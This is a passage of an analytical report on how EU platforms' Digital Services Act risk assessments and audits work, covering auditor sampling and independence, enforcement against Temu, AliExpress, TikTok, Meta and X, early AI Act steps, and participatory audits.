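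The best reply to this criticism is that companies have good reasons to learn from complaints even if no specific rule requires it. A platform pays for each dispute that goes to an outside body, so a filter that keeps making the same mistake costs it money. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which access to outside dispute settlement made providers' moderation decisions more accurate. A company that reverses millions of its own decisions would also struggle to persuade an auditor that it had assessed its moderation properly if it hadn't examined those reversals.

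The financial part of this reply is fairly weak at present. In the experiment, the outside decisions were binding and complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. Neither is true of the current system. All the very large platforms together had about 15,000 disputes in six months, so the fees are unlikely to worry a company the size of Meta.

Regulatory pressure is more convincing, because the Commission has begun to treat poor reporting tools as a failure to reduce systemic risk. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements, partly because users lacked adequate tools to report them. The findings (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026) came after four yearly risk assessments in which the risk had remained largely unchanged. Appeals Centre Europe also believes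 its decisions can serve as a "heatmap" of systemic risks. Between April and September 2026, it received more eligible disputes about fraud and scams than about any other policy area.

A map of harms based on complaints would still omit those that people cannot see or have no procedure to contest. It would include the patient's case, because Instagram had to tell her about the removal, but not the cases of the applicant or the teenager with the endless feed.

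## What do the published risk assessments and audits show?

Very large services have published three rounds of reports under the DSA, in November 2024, 2025 and 2026. The reports describe the companies' procedures at length, and a few auditors have criticised their clients sharply. The reports contain much less evidence on whether the services have become safer, because companies rarely publish the measurements that could show it. All of this evidence comes from the DSA, since the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet.

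### The 2026 reports

Scott and Jahangir found that the latest reports of 12 services repeatedly discuss age checks, generative AI, scams and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with the guidelines. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 get onto the service and that criminals recruit children there. These reports improve on the first round, when Eurochild's *Online platforms' risk assessment reports under the DSA fall short* found fundamental flaws in the reports of all six platforms it examined.

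Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adult users' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. This shows that an auditor can contradict the client that pays it, but the first adverse opinion did not change Pornhub's position.

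Most companies described generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but it appears in their 2026 assessments of nearly every kind of harm. Google added the risks that people turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The online marketplace AliExpress reported that AI makes fake reviews harder to tell from real ones. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. This count doesn't show what share of AI-generated videos TikTok labelled, which would be nearly all of them if people uploaded 80 million but only a quarter if they uploaded 300 million.

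X's report acknowledged that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but according to Scott and Jahangir, it treated this mostly as a problem of AI content made elsewhere. X's own chatbot, Grok, is built into the platform, and the Commission is investigating whether Grok spread manipulated sexual images there.

That choice affects which measures look sufficient. Before the 2026 report, AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* listed X's existing measures, including labels for manipulated media and digital fingerprints that block known intimate images. Fingerprints can't block an image that Grok has just made, because they only match images that have already been reported and added to a database. If the images come from X's own tool, the obvious measure is to stop the tool from making them. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems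 under Digital Services Act* also questions whether X assessed Grok's functions before launching them, as the DSA requires for features with a critical impact.

### What do the companies measure?

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed the risk assessments that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube made in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It looked only at fundamental rights and judged the reports against its own earlier recommendations, which may go beyond what the law requires. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) concludes that the reports became easier to read over the three years but that their content did not meaningfully improve.

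The companies generally list their risk categories and the factors they consider, which ECNL calls good practice, but they do not explain how they got from those factors to a rating. TikTok rated the remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" and named the five rights it considers most relevant, but did not rate them separately. X sorts risks into three tiers but does not publish the thresholds between them. Facebook described how its filters can harm free expression, such as by removing harmless posts, but not how often this happened during the year.

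When the companies do give figures, they often measure something easier than what matters. X, for example, restricts the reach of some posts and labels them. It reported that users appealed about 2% of the labels and that it reversed 1% of the appealed labels, and it concluded that it was roughly 99% accurate. If X labelled 10,000 posts, users would appeal about 200 of the labels and X would reverse about two. The 99% is the share of those 200 labels that X itself upheld, and it doesn't measure accuracy on the other 9,800 posts.

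ECNL also compares two figures from TikTok. The company reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate, yet in the first half of 2025 it restored about 43% of the content in more than three million complaints. Both figures could be right, because the second covers only content that users complained about. If TikTok removed 1,000 videos, 20 of them by mistake, and the owners of those 20 and of 27 others complained, it would restore about 43% of the disputed videos while being 98% accurate overall. ECNL treats the 43% as a high error rate that TikTok should have explained, but its better point is that TikTok's risk assessment does not discuss how the two figures relate.

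YouTube's figures are even harder to interpret. According to ECNL, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 decisions that users appealed in the first half of 2025, or 51%. Maynard's figure for the second half of the year was 9.6%. Either YouTube's decisions improved greatly within months, or there was a change in who complained or how the company counted complaints. A risk assessment would be the natural place to explain the drop.

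A second review, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), reached similar conclusions about elections and public debate. Two civil society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, compared the reports published in 2024 and 2025 for the same five platforms and Google Search, adding LinkedIn in the second year. The review rates companies on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". On whether outsiders can tell if a mitigation works, it rated Meta's reports "very weak" and those of Google and LinkedIn "weak". These scores are judgements, but their basis is easy to check in the companies' reports, which list many measures but give no starting values to compare later results with.

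Liberties and EPD also criticise the companies for blaming most risks on "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread disinformation. The companies say much less about whether their own ranking systems reward angry or misleading posts. A company that thinks the problem is fake accounts will remove them, but its ranking system will go on promoting the same kind of post from real accounts.

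### A comparison with internal documents

Evidence from lawsuits in the United States suggests that companies have more measurements than they publish. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the 2025 risk assessments of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram with internal documents and expert reports from cases about harm to minors.

The companies' risk assessments list measures such as screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls, but internal data show that very few minors use them, often fewer than 2%. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. TikTok at first would not launch a new screen-time tool if it reduced use of the app by more than 5%.

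Both companies also keep detailed data on signs of compulsive use, late-night use and unwanted contact from adults. Internal studies classed millions of American minors' use as "objectively harmful" or "problematic", according to Chapman and Steinberg, but such data are largely missing from the EU reports.

Many of these documents became public through a filing by school districts that are suing the companies and had an incentive to pick the most damaging ones. The figures concern American users, and Chapman and Steinberg describe the evidence as incomplete. Still, a parent or an auditor could hardly judge a break reminder without knowing that almost nobody turns it on. Article 35 requires mitigation to be effective, and a list of features doesn't show whether it is.

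### How did the auditors test?

An auditor can demand data that the public never sees, so a good audit could make up for a vague risk assessment. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the first audits did this. It compared how auditors tested three duties that depend on algorithms, using four reports from 2024 on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Two researchers read each report in full and recorded its tests, evidence, stated limits and conclusions.

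| Duty | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not obtain enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Checked how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
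| Do not target advertising with sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Relied on the advertiser's contractual responsibility for its data | Checked that the system blocks advertisements with banned keywords |

The same legal duty led to very different tests. The approach for Facebook and Instagram would count a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 as an adult, while YouTube's auditor at least considered other data about the user. Blocking keywords would stop an advertiser from typing "depression" but not from reaching the same people based on what they watch.

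Solarova and colleagues also noticed that companies seemed to get worse results when their auditors were open about what they could not verify. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not verify how the recommender behaved throughout the year and reached negative conclusions. Other auditors faced similar difficulties but said less about them and reached positive conclusions. This pattern is worth checking, but four reports are too few to confirm it. The researchers saw only the public versions, so the auditors may have done more technical work than they described.

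The deeper problem is that these firms use methods from financial auditing. They interview managers, inspect documents and check that a control works on the day they test it. An approval process for invoices will probably work the same way next month, but a recommender keeps changing as it learns from new data. Documents can also be misleading, and an auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would not notice if they were false. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations with "You commented on similar videos" to accounts that had never commented on anything.

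### How many posts should an auditor check?

Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 services' first reports to see how companies and auditors chose which content or decisions to check. Snapchat did best among the companies, taking daily random samples and stating a margin of error. YouTube estimates what share of views goes to videos that break its rules, but did not publish its sample size. Among auditors, EY explained its approach most clearly. For anything that happened more than 250 times, EY checked 25 cases, and at least 15 more if it found a failure. In its audit of the online shop Zalando, Deloitte tested 16 notices from users.

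A sample of 25 seems absurdly small for a platform with millions of decisions, but the size of the platform hardly matters. A random sample of a given size is about as precise for 30 million decisions as for 30,000. The trouble is that 25 is a small number in itself:

- If 10% of the decisions were wrong, a sample of 25 would miss the problem entirely about 7% of the time.
- If 5% were wrong, it would miss the problem about 28% of the time.
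- With 16 cases and 10% wrong, it would miss the problem about 19% of the time.

These samples can be reasonable for checking whether a company follows a procedure, such as replying to every notice, but they are far too small to measure how common a harm is. Estimating a share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to about 385 cases. Rare harms require larger samples. If one in 1,000 videos recommended to minors encourages self-harm, a sample of 385 would contain none of them about two times in three, and an auditor would need roughly 3,000 videos for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

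Sekwenz and colleagues recommend designing samples for each risk. For illegal hate speech, an auditor might divide posts by language and draw a separate sample from each group, since a single random sample would contain few or no Maltese posts. They also want two trained people to classify each post independently, using a written guide to the relevant law. A supervisory team would settle disagreements, and the auditor would publish how often the two agreed.

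How agreement is measured also matters. Suppose two lawyers classify the same 100 posts, each finds 10 illegal, and they agree on 90 posts. Since both call most posts legal, they would agree on about 82 by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures the paper suggests, corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement. The lawyers agreed that a post was illegal in only five cases, so the audit's result would depend heavily on which lawyer did the work.

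The method costs more than the current one, but a very large service could afford it. A sample of 385 short videos in each of the EU's 24 official languages comes to 9,240 videos. If two people each spend two minutes on every video, the work takes 616 hours, or about a month for a team of four. Dividing the sample further, by age group or type of content, would multiply the cost, and according to the paper, the groups can become too numerous or too small to interpret.

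Sampling also tests only whether individual posts are harmful, but the risk of an endless feed often lies in a long run of similar posts. Solarova and colleagues therefore suggest adding tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. Half are given ages from 14 to 17 and half from 18 to 25, and both groups have the same range of interests. The auditor then counts how many advertisements match those interests.

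Under the rule Solarova and colleagues propose, the auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless minors see significantly fewer such advertisements than adults. If a test uses too few accounts, the auditor could easily miss a real difference and wrongly conclude that a compliant platform profiles minors. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts are technically demanding to build and do not behave like real teenagers, and that other researchers often fail to reproduce the results of such tests.

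### Who chooses the auditor and the standard?

Better methods will not help much if nobody has a reason to use them. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, and the market is small. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025).

X's first auditor was FTI Consulting, which later criticised Pornhub. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. It found, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommender system and use of data affect those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of its data risks but did not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's continuing investigation, and then hired BDO for the second audit. BDO gave no conclusion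 on the matters under investigation.

After one year, X replaced an auditor that had criticized it with a firm that, as Albert points out, it could expect to withhold its opinion. BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG all belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and other EU rules require companies to do so periodically to keep auditors from growing too close to their clients.

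The group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor has not seen. That is a fair reason for caution, but an auditor could still draw a conclusion from its own evidence and explain this limit, as FTI did. Withholding conclusions leaves the public with less information about the companies under the most suspicion. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

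The companies and their auditors also largely set the standard themselves. In at least three first-round audits, for example, the auditor recommended a clearer internal policy on when a new feature needs an assessment before launch, but did not say that any particular feature should have had one. An auditor who takes that approach can confirm that the company follows its own policy without judging whether the policy is adequate.

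KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares results from the second round of audits for 23 services. Its counts are useful, although KPMG is one of the main auditors.

| Audit conclusions | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All duties, 2024 | 72% | 17% | 11% | Left out |
| All duties, 2025 | 79% | 15% | 6% | Left out |
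| Assessing systemic risks, Article 34(1), 2025 | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing systemic risks, Article 35(1), 2025 | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were much less satisfied with the two central duties than with the rest, even excluding the cases without a conclusion. But they mostly expressed this through comments, many of which asked for better documentation. Of the 23 overall opinions, 19 were negative, and a single failure is enough to make an overall opinion negative.

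A positive audit opinion can also mislead. The pornographic streaming site Stripchat was the only service with a wholly positive audit in 2025. In March 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other sites had not assessed the risks to minors thoroughly enough (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission finds that Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos are not complying*). An advocacy group, the Digital Intimacy Coalition, also judged Stripchat's risk assessment to be below basic DSA standards (Brandstätter, 2026, *Big porn sites fail to meet EU risk assessment standards*). The Commission could still change its view, but anyone who relied on the audit would have had no warning of these concerns.

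Solarova and colleagues mention alternatives such as compulsory rotation of audit firms and publicly funded auditors. Rotation every few years would not have prevented X's choice, since X wanted to change auditors. A public body that assigned auditors to companies would address the conflict of interest more directly, though it would have to hire from the few people who understand recommender systems.

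### Are the reports improving?

In the system's defense, it is very young. The first DSA auditors had to judge duties that no one had audited before, whereas financial auditors have had generations to agree on standards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes much of the variation in the first round of reports to the lack of formal guidance from the Commission. Among critics of those reports, Liberties and EPD welcomed the companies' openness and work on methods, and the digital rights network EDRi noted useful practices in its feedback.

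The guidelines on minors support this reply. Once the Commission had set out its expectations, most companies began to compare themselves with them. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's own journal, Compact, suggests that companies could use the guidelines as audit benchmarks and explain any departures, and that auditors could challenge them. Auditors would then have a standard that the company did not write.

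Auditors have also been willing to issue negative conclusions. Wikipedia was the only service without one in the first round and had the highest share of them in the second, although Albert's account indicates that it kept the same auditor. In 2025, 43% of the audits that covered the duty to tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content found a breach, up from 15% a year earlier.

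This criticism is possible because the reports are published. ECNL needed several years of reports to show that they had barely improved in substance. Readers can also track what a company adds. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, counted 19 "problem areas" in Facebook's first published assessment, and there were 22 in 2025. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' documents, now keeps every version of the risk assessments so that a company cannot rewrite an old one unnoticed. Regulators also make comparisons, and adopted their second yearly overview of systemic risks on 1 July 2026, according to AKOS's *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026).

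KPMG finds that companies' systems for assessing risk have matured, while Liberties and EPD see no substantive progress in how companies handle risks to public debate. Both may be right, because KPMG counts audit conclusions, which depend heavily on procedures and records, while Liberties and EPD look for evidence of results. Some of the improvement in the audit figures is also unrelated to changes on the platforms. X, for example, had negative conclusions on systemic risk in the first round and none on any duty in the second, after it changed auditors.

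The methods are new, which is a better excuse for vague standards than for missing data. Platforms could have published how many teenagers use a break reminder before auditing practices were settled.

### What the reports say about users

The audits are most informative about users' dealings with the company. KPMG's comparison describes reporting forms that require an account, complaints that go unanswered for too long, and decisions that do not mention the right to go to an outside dispute body. A user who reported an illegal post and never heard back could find that experience described fairly accurately.

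The published assessments and audits contain much less about what it is like to use the service. According to Solarova and colleagues, auditors in the first round did not examine whether people understand the recommender settings or notice any difference after changing them. In the second round, one auditor gave a negative conclusion on the duty to avoid manipulative design because of a service's infinite scroll and time-limited offers. It was the only negative conclusion on that duty, but it shows that auditors can examine how a design affects people's choices.

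ECNL found other gaps in the risk assessments. None of the five platforms seriously examined how its own collection of personal data affects privacy. YouTube, for example, discussed outsiders' access to data but not its own profiling for advertising. The companies also paid too little attention to differences between EU countries and languages. None rigorously analysed how its safety measures affect people's rights, although several now admit that automated moderation can remove lawful posts.

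The companies report that they consult outsiders. X (2025) spent about three pages of its August assessment on this. According to ECNL, X named a few civil society organisations, but governments and law enforcement dominated the process. Facebook listed topics it had collected feedback on, such as women's safety, but did not give the main comments or its response to them. TikTok mentioned attending RightsCon, a digital rights conference, but did not say what it learned there.

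ECNL also objects that the companies ignored critical research by groups such as Amnesty International. This is a little unfair in one case, because the Amnesty study of TikTok it cites dates from October 2025, probably too late for that year's assessment. But Liberties and EPD, working separately, found no traceable evidence in any of the reports that outside advice had changed a mitigation measure. For example, a parent might warn a video platform in March that her son dismisses every break reminder, then read its whole report in November without learning whether anyone had considered her warning.

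## Have regulators acted against poor risk assessment?

Yes, but the only fines so far have gone to online marketplaces. By early December 2026, the European Commission had fined Temu and AliExpress under the DSA for poor risk assessments. It had also made preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta, and it was still investigating X over sexual images made by its chatbot, Grok. The only known enforcement steps under the AI Act have been requests for information.

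In a DSA case, the Commission first opens formal proceedings. If it then suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings, which the company can contest. The case can end with a final decision and a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, or with commitments that the company offers and the Commission makes legally binding without finding a breach.

The table separates cases about assessing and reducing systemic risks from cases about other duties.

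| Duty | Company and subject | Opened | Latest step | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Temu: illegal products | October 2024 | Final decision, May 2026: €200 million | 19 |
| Systemic risk | AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | Final decision, July 2026: €550 million | 28 |
| Systemic risk | TikTok: repetitive feed | February 2024 | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | 33 |
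| Systemic risk | Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 |
| Systemic risk | Pornhub, Stripchat and two other sites: minors | May 2025 | Preliminary findings, March 2026 | 10 |
| Systemic risk | X: sexual images made by Grok | January 2026 | Investigation | – |
| Other | X: advertising register, data for researchers, blue checkmark | December 2023 | Final decision, December 2025: €120 million | 24 |
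| Other | AliExpress: advertising transparency, recommender systems, tracing of sellers | March 2024 | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 |
| Other | Meta: reporting and appeals | April 2024 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 |

### Temu and AliExpress

An independent organisation bought chargers and baby toys on Temu and tested them for the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. The announcement gives no exact percentages and does not describe the selection as random, so the tests show that dangerous products were easy to find on Temu, but not what share of its products were dangerous.

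The European Commission fined Temu for its 2024 risk assessment alone, without ruling on whether its safety measures were adequate. The assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu itself, and it seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also did not properly examine how Temu's recommender system, and the influencers who earn commission on sales, could spread these products.

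Temu called the fine disproportionate. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), the company said that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. That may be true, although the Commission also examined an interim report from 2025. But if later improvements excused a poor assessment, a company could safely wait for the Commission to object before assessing its risks properly.

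The AliExpress decision covers both risk assessment and mitigation. The Commission found that AliExpress had not realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload. The company's assessment used only one quantitative indicator, which did not adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing. In their own tests, Commission staff found that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. Some stayed on sale for weeks after AliExpress had detected them. Sellers could also avoid stricter checks by listing a product in the wrong category.

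AliExpress also considers its fine disproportionate. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports the company's claim that the Commission ignored its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements. The Commission lowered the fine because the DSA is a new law, so later fines for similar failures could be higher.

In June 2025, the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress on several duties, but the same day it issued preliminary findings against the company on a separate matter, illegal products. An independent trustee reports to the Commission on the commitments every year, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. However, Jahangir reports that the Commission found the commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and external verification.

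As well as being fined, Temu had to submit an action plan by 28 August and AliExpress by 20 October. The European Board for Digital Services has a month to give its opinion on each plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide. On that timetable, the Commission would decide on AliExpress's plan around 20 December. The Commission doesn't have to follow the Board's opinion. When X submitted a plan after its fine, the Board considered some measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it.

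### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

Testing for the harm in the TikTok case is much harder than testing a charger. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its For You feed draws people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects that can become harmful when repeated.

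According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Such a video might show what a slim woman eats in a day. Seeing one probably doesn't harm a teenager, but seeing 300 may.

The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their testing tools, but that they did not need the exact algorithm. They concluded that TikTok's safeguards do not work:

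- "dispersion", which is meant to mix other subjects into the feed, is ineffective;
- refreshing the feed helps only briefly;
- the "not interested" button stops having an effect after a while.

TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows why TikTok's 2025 assessment was weak. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "medium" based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show a teenager videos on the same sad theme all evening.

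TikTok may have had far better evidence of whether its safeguards worked than a count of removed videos. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to limit repeated exposure from about 10% of its users, as a control group. That group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Whatever the ethics of such an experiment, it would let TikTok compare the feeds of people with and without the changes.

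TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence, but outside researchers cannot repeat the tests because officials are keeping the specific methods secret. The officials fear that platforms would otherwise adjust their systems to pass. That fear is reasonable, but the secrecy also means other platforms cannot learn from the tests how much repetition is too much.

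The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want to see, instead of on signals such as how long they watch a video. It said this in its third set of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, after findings on addictive design in February and on the protection of minors in July. It has also accused Meta of causing addiction through its apps, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. In September, the Commission proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from choosing content for children solely on the basis of signals such as viewing time. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

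### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Facebook and Instagram have shown Europeans millions of scam advertisements, billions of times in total, according to the European Commission's preliminary findings of 3 December 2026. A typical advertisement uses a fake video of a public figure claiming to have made money from an investment. Clicking on it leads to a fraudulent website, which may ask for payment details.

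The Commission objects to both Meta's analysis and its safeguards. It says Meta did not adequately assess how likely and how severe the risk was, or examine tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as these fake endorsements. It also says Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in large numbers, often automatically, and did not give people who recognised the advertisements adequate tools to report them.

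Meta identified the risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and the risk remained largely unchanged. The Commission opened its case in April 2024, after the first assessment, so Meta completed the other three during the investigation.

The case therefore tests whether the DSA requires companies to learn from each year's risk assessment or only to repeat it. Suppose that in March, people report an advertisement in which a fake newsreader recommends an investment. A company that learns from its assessments would look for the same video on other accounts, find out how those accounts passed its checks, and fix the checks. In its August assessment, it would record whether the fix had worked. A company that only repeats the assessment would list fraud as a risk again, with much the same safeguards.

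The Commission treats Meta's failure to learn as a failure of mitigation. This avoids the gap that yearly assessments leave for dangers that appear between them, because Meta had already identified this risk and had a duty to reduce it all year. The case is therefore a fairly easy one for continuing responsibility. Even if the Commission wins, the case will not settle what a company must do about a danger it has not yet noticed.

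A risk can stay the same even when a company has improved its safeguards. Suppose scammers submitted one million advertisements in the first year and Meta blocked 80% of them, so that 200,000 got through. If they submitted four million in the fourth year and Meta blocked 95%, 200,000 would still get through. The more specific objections, about fake accounts, scammers' tactics and reporting tools, are therefore stronger evidence of a breach than the lack of change.

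The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are, train its reviewers better and let people easily report large numbers of suspected scams. It also wants Meta to exchange warning signs with banks and other trusted organisations. This could give Meta information it lacks, because Meta can see who clicked on an advertisement but a victim's bank is more likely to learn that she lost money.

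Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and says it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to Associated Press reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission has not set a date for a final decision.

### The two cases against X

The €120 million fine on X in December 2025 was the first under the DSA, but it did not concern risk assessment. The Commission found that X's public register of advertisements was not transparent enough and that X did not give researchers proper access to public data. It also found that the blue checkmark could mislead users about whether an account was genuine, because people could buy it without X meaningfully verifying who they were.

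These duties are more specific than the duty to assess systemic risk. An official can check whether the register names the company that paid for an advertisement. To judge a risk assessment, the official also has to decide what a diligent company would have investigated. The investigation that led to the fine also raised this kind of question about X's handling of illegal content and disinformation, but the fine did not resolve it.

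The Grok investigation, which concerns systemic risk, began in January 2026 after people used Grok to make sexual images of real women without their consent. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. X announced that month that it had stopped Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. If that measure works, it reduces later harm, but it cannot replace an assessment that X should have made before launch.

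X was still under investigation on 1 December, according to Scott and Jahangir. A final decision could do much to clarify which new features are likely to have the "critical impact" that requires a risk assessment before launch. Very few new features would qualify if adding an image generator to a social network does not.

### Evidence from outside the companies

In each of its cases against Temu, AliExpress, TikTok and Meta, the Commission used both outside evidence and evidence from the companies themselves, such as their risk assessments, internal documents or answers to formal questions.

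The consumer organisation BEUC, which represents 45 groups in 31 countries, filed complaints against Temu in May 2024. According to Jahangir, the complaints helped to trigger the investigation. In February 2025, BEUC published tests of toys sold on Temu, some of which contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm. BEUC campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the Commission had products tested separately and also used data from customs and product safety authorities.

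In the Meta case, the Commission used complaints it received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian Digital Services Coordinators, but it doesn't specify who originally made them. The case shows that a complaint to a national coordinator can become evidence about a whole platform. BEUC says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that it also shared evidence with the Commission and asked it to speed up the investigation.

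According to Jahangir, the Board's second annual report found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' assessments had missed. But most people who submit such evidence wait years to learn whether it had any effect. BEUC, for example, complained about Temu two years before the fine.

The first yearly audits offered no earlier answer for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, since their auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk.

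### What has happened under the AI Act?

The only known enforcement steps since August 2026 are requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, including questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents and risk assessments. Mätzler and Uuk describe these requests, but neither mentions a finding of breach or a fine.

A request for information is an early step and does not accuse the company of anything. It can still have some effect, because a company that has to explain how an incident changed its risk assessment has a reason to update it. If the AI Office finds a breach by a general-purpose model provider, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

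No authority can yet punish the vendor of a CV-screening tool under the AI Act for poor risk management, because the high-risk rules do not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. The new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent could lead to a case sooner, and the AI Office would be responsible for enforcing it against Grok as part of X.

### Political objections

The US government regards DSA enforcement as an attack on American companies and free speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on X an attack on American technology platforms and the American people. Later in December 2025, the United States imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and on four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. It accused all five of pressing American platforms to censor American views.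 Such bans could discourage other groups from gathering evidence for the Commission.

The fines give this objection little support. Two of the three, including the largest, went to Chinese-founded marketplaces over unsafe or counterfeit products. The third fine, on X, did not require the company to delete any opinions.

The objection is stronger against the TikTok case, which concerns lawful videos. Officials stress that they are not asking TikTok to remove anything. But if TikTok showed fewer videos about sadness in a row, someone who makes videos about living with depression might lose some of her audience. Recommendations based on what viewers ask for would limit this loss, because people who want her videos could still ask for them.

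Consumer groups complain that the Commission is too slow. After 31 months, the Meta case has produced only preliminary findings, while the pornography cases reached that stage in ten months and the Temu case took 19 months from start to fine. Fear of American retaliation could explain some of the difference. The kind of evidence needed could also explain some of it, since a laboratory can test a charger in a day, whereas investigators of scam advertisements have to trace fake accounts that keep changing. The Temu case fits both explanations, because the company was founded in China and the products were easy to test.

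## How do participatory audits work, and what have they found?

In a participatory audit, the people who experience a system's effects set the standards for judging it and do some or all of the testing. In a participatory audit of TikTok's feed, for example, teenagers and their parents would help decide how much repetition is too much, which the European Commission and its experts decided in the actual case. The published examples, mostly small research studies, suggest that people without technical training notice possible harms easily but struggle to measure them, and that they can overlook a fault in a system that seems to work well.

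### What makes an audit participatory?

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes participatory audits from expert audits by who sets the standard. An expert auditor usually starts from a standard that someone else has written, such as a law, a company's benchmark or a technical measure of accuracy. In a participatory audit, participants set the standard. For the CV-screening tool, an expert might compare the shares of men and women on the shortlist, while applicants might care more about whether the tool penalises parental leave, or whether anyone can tell them why it ranked them low.

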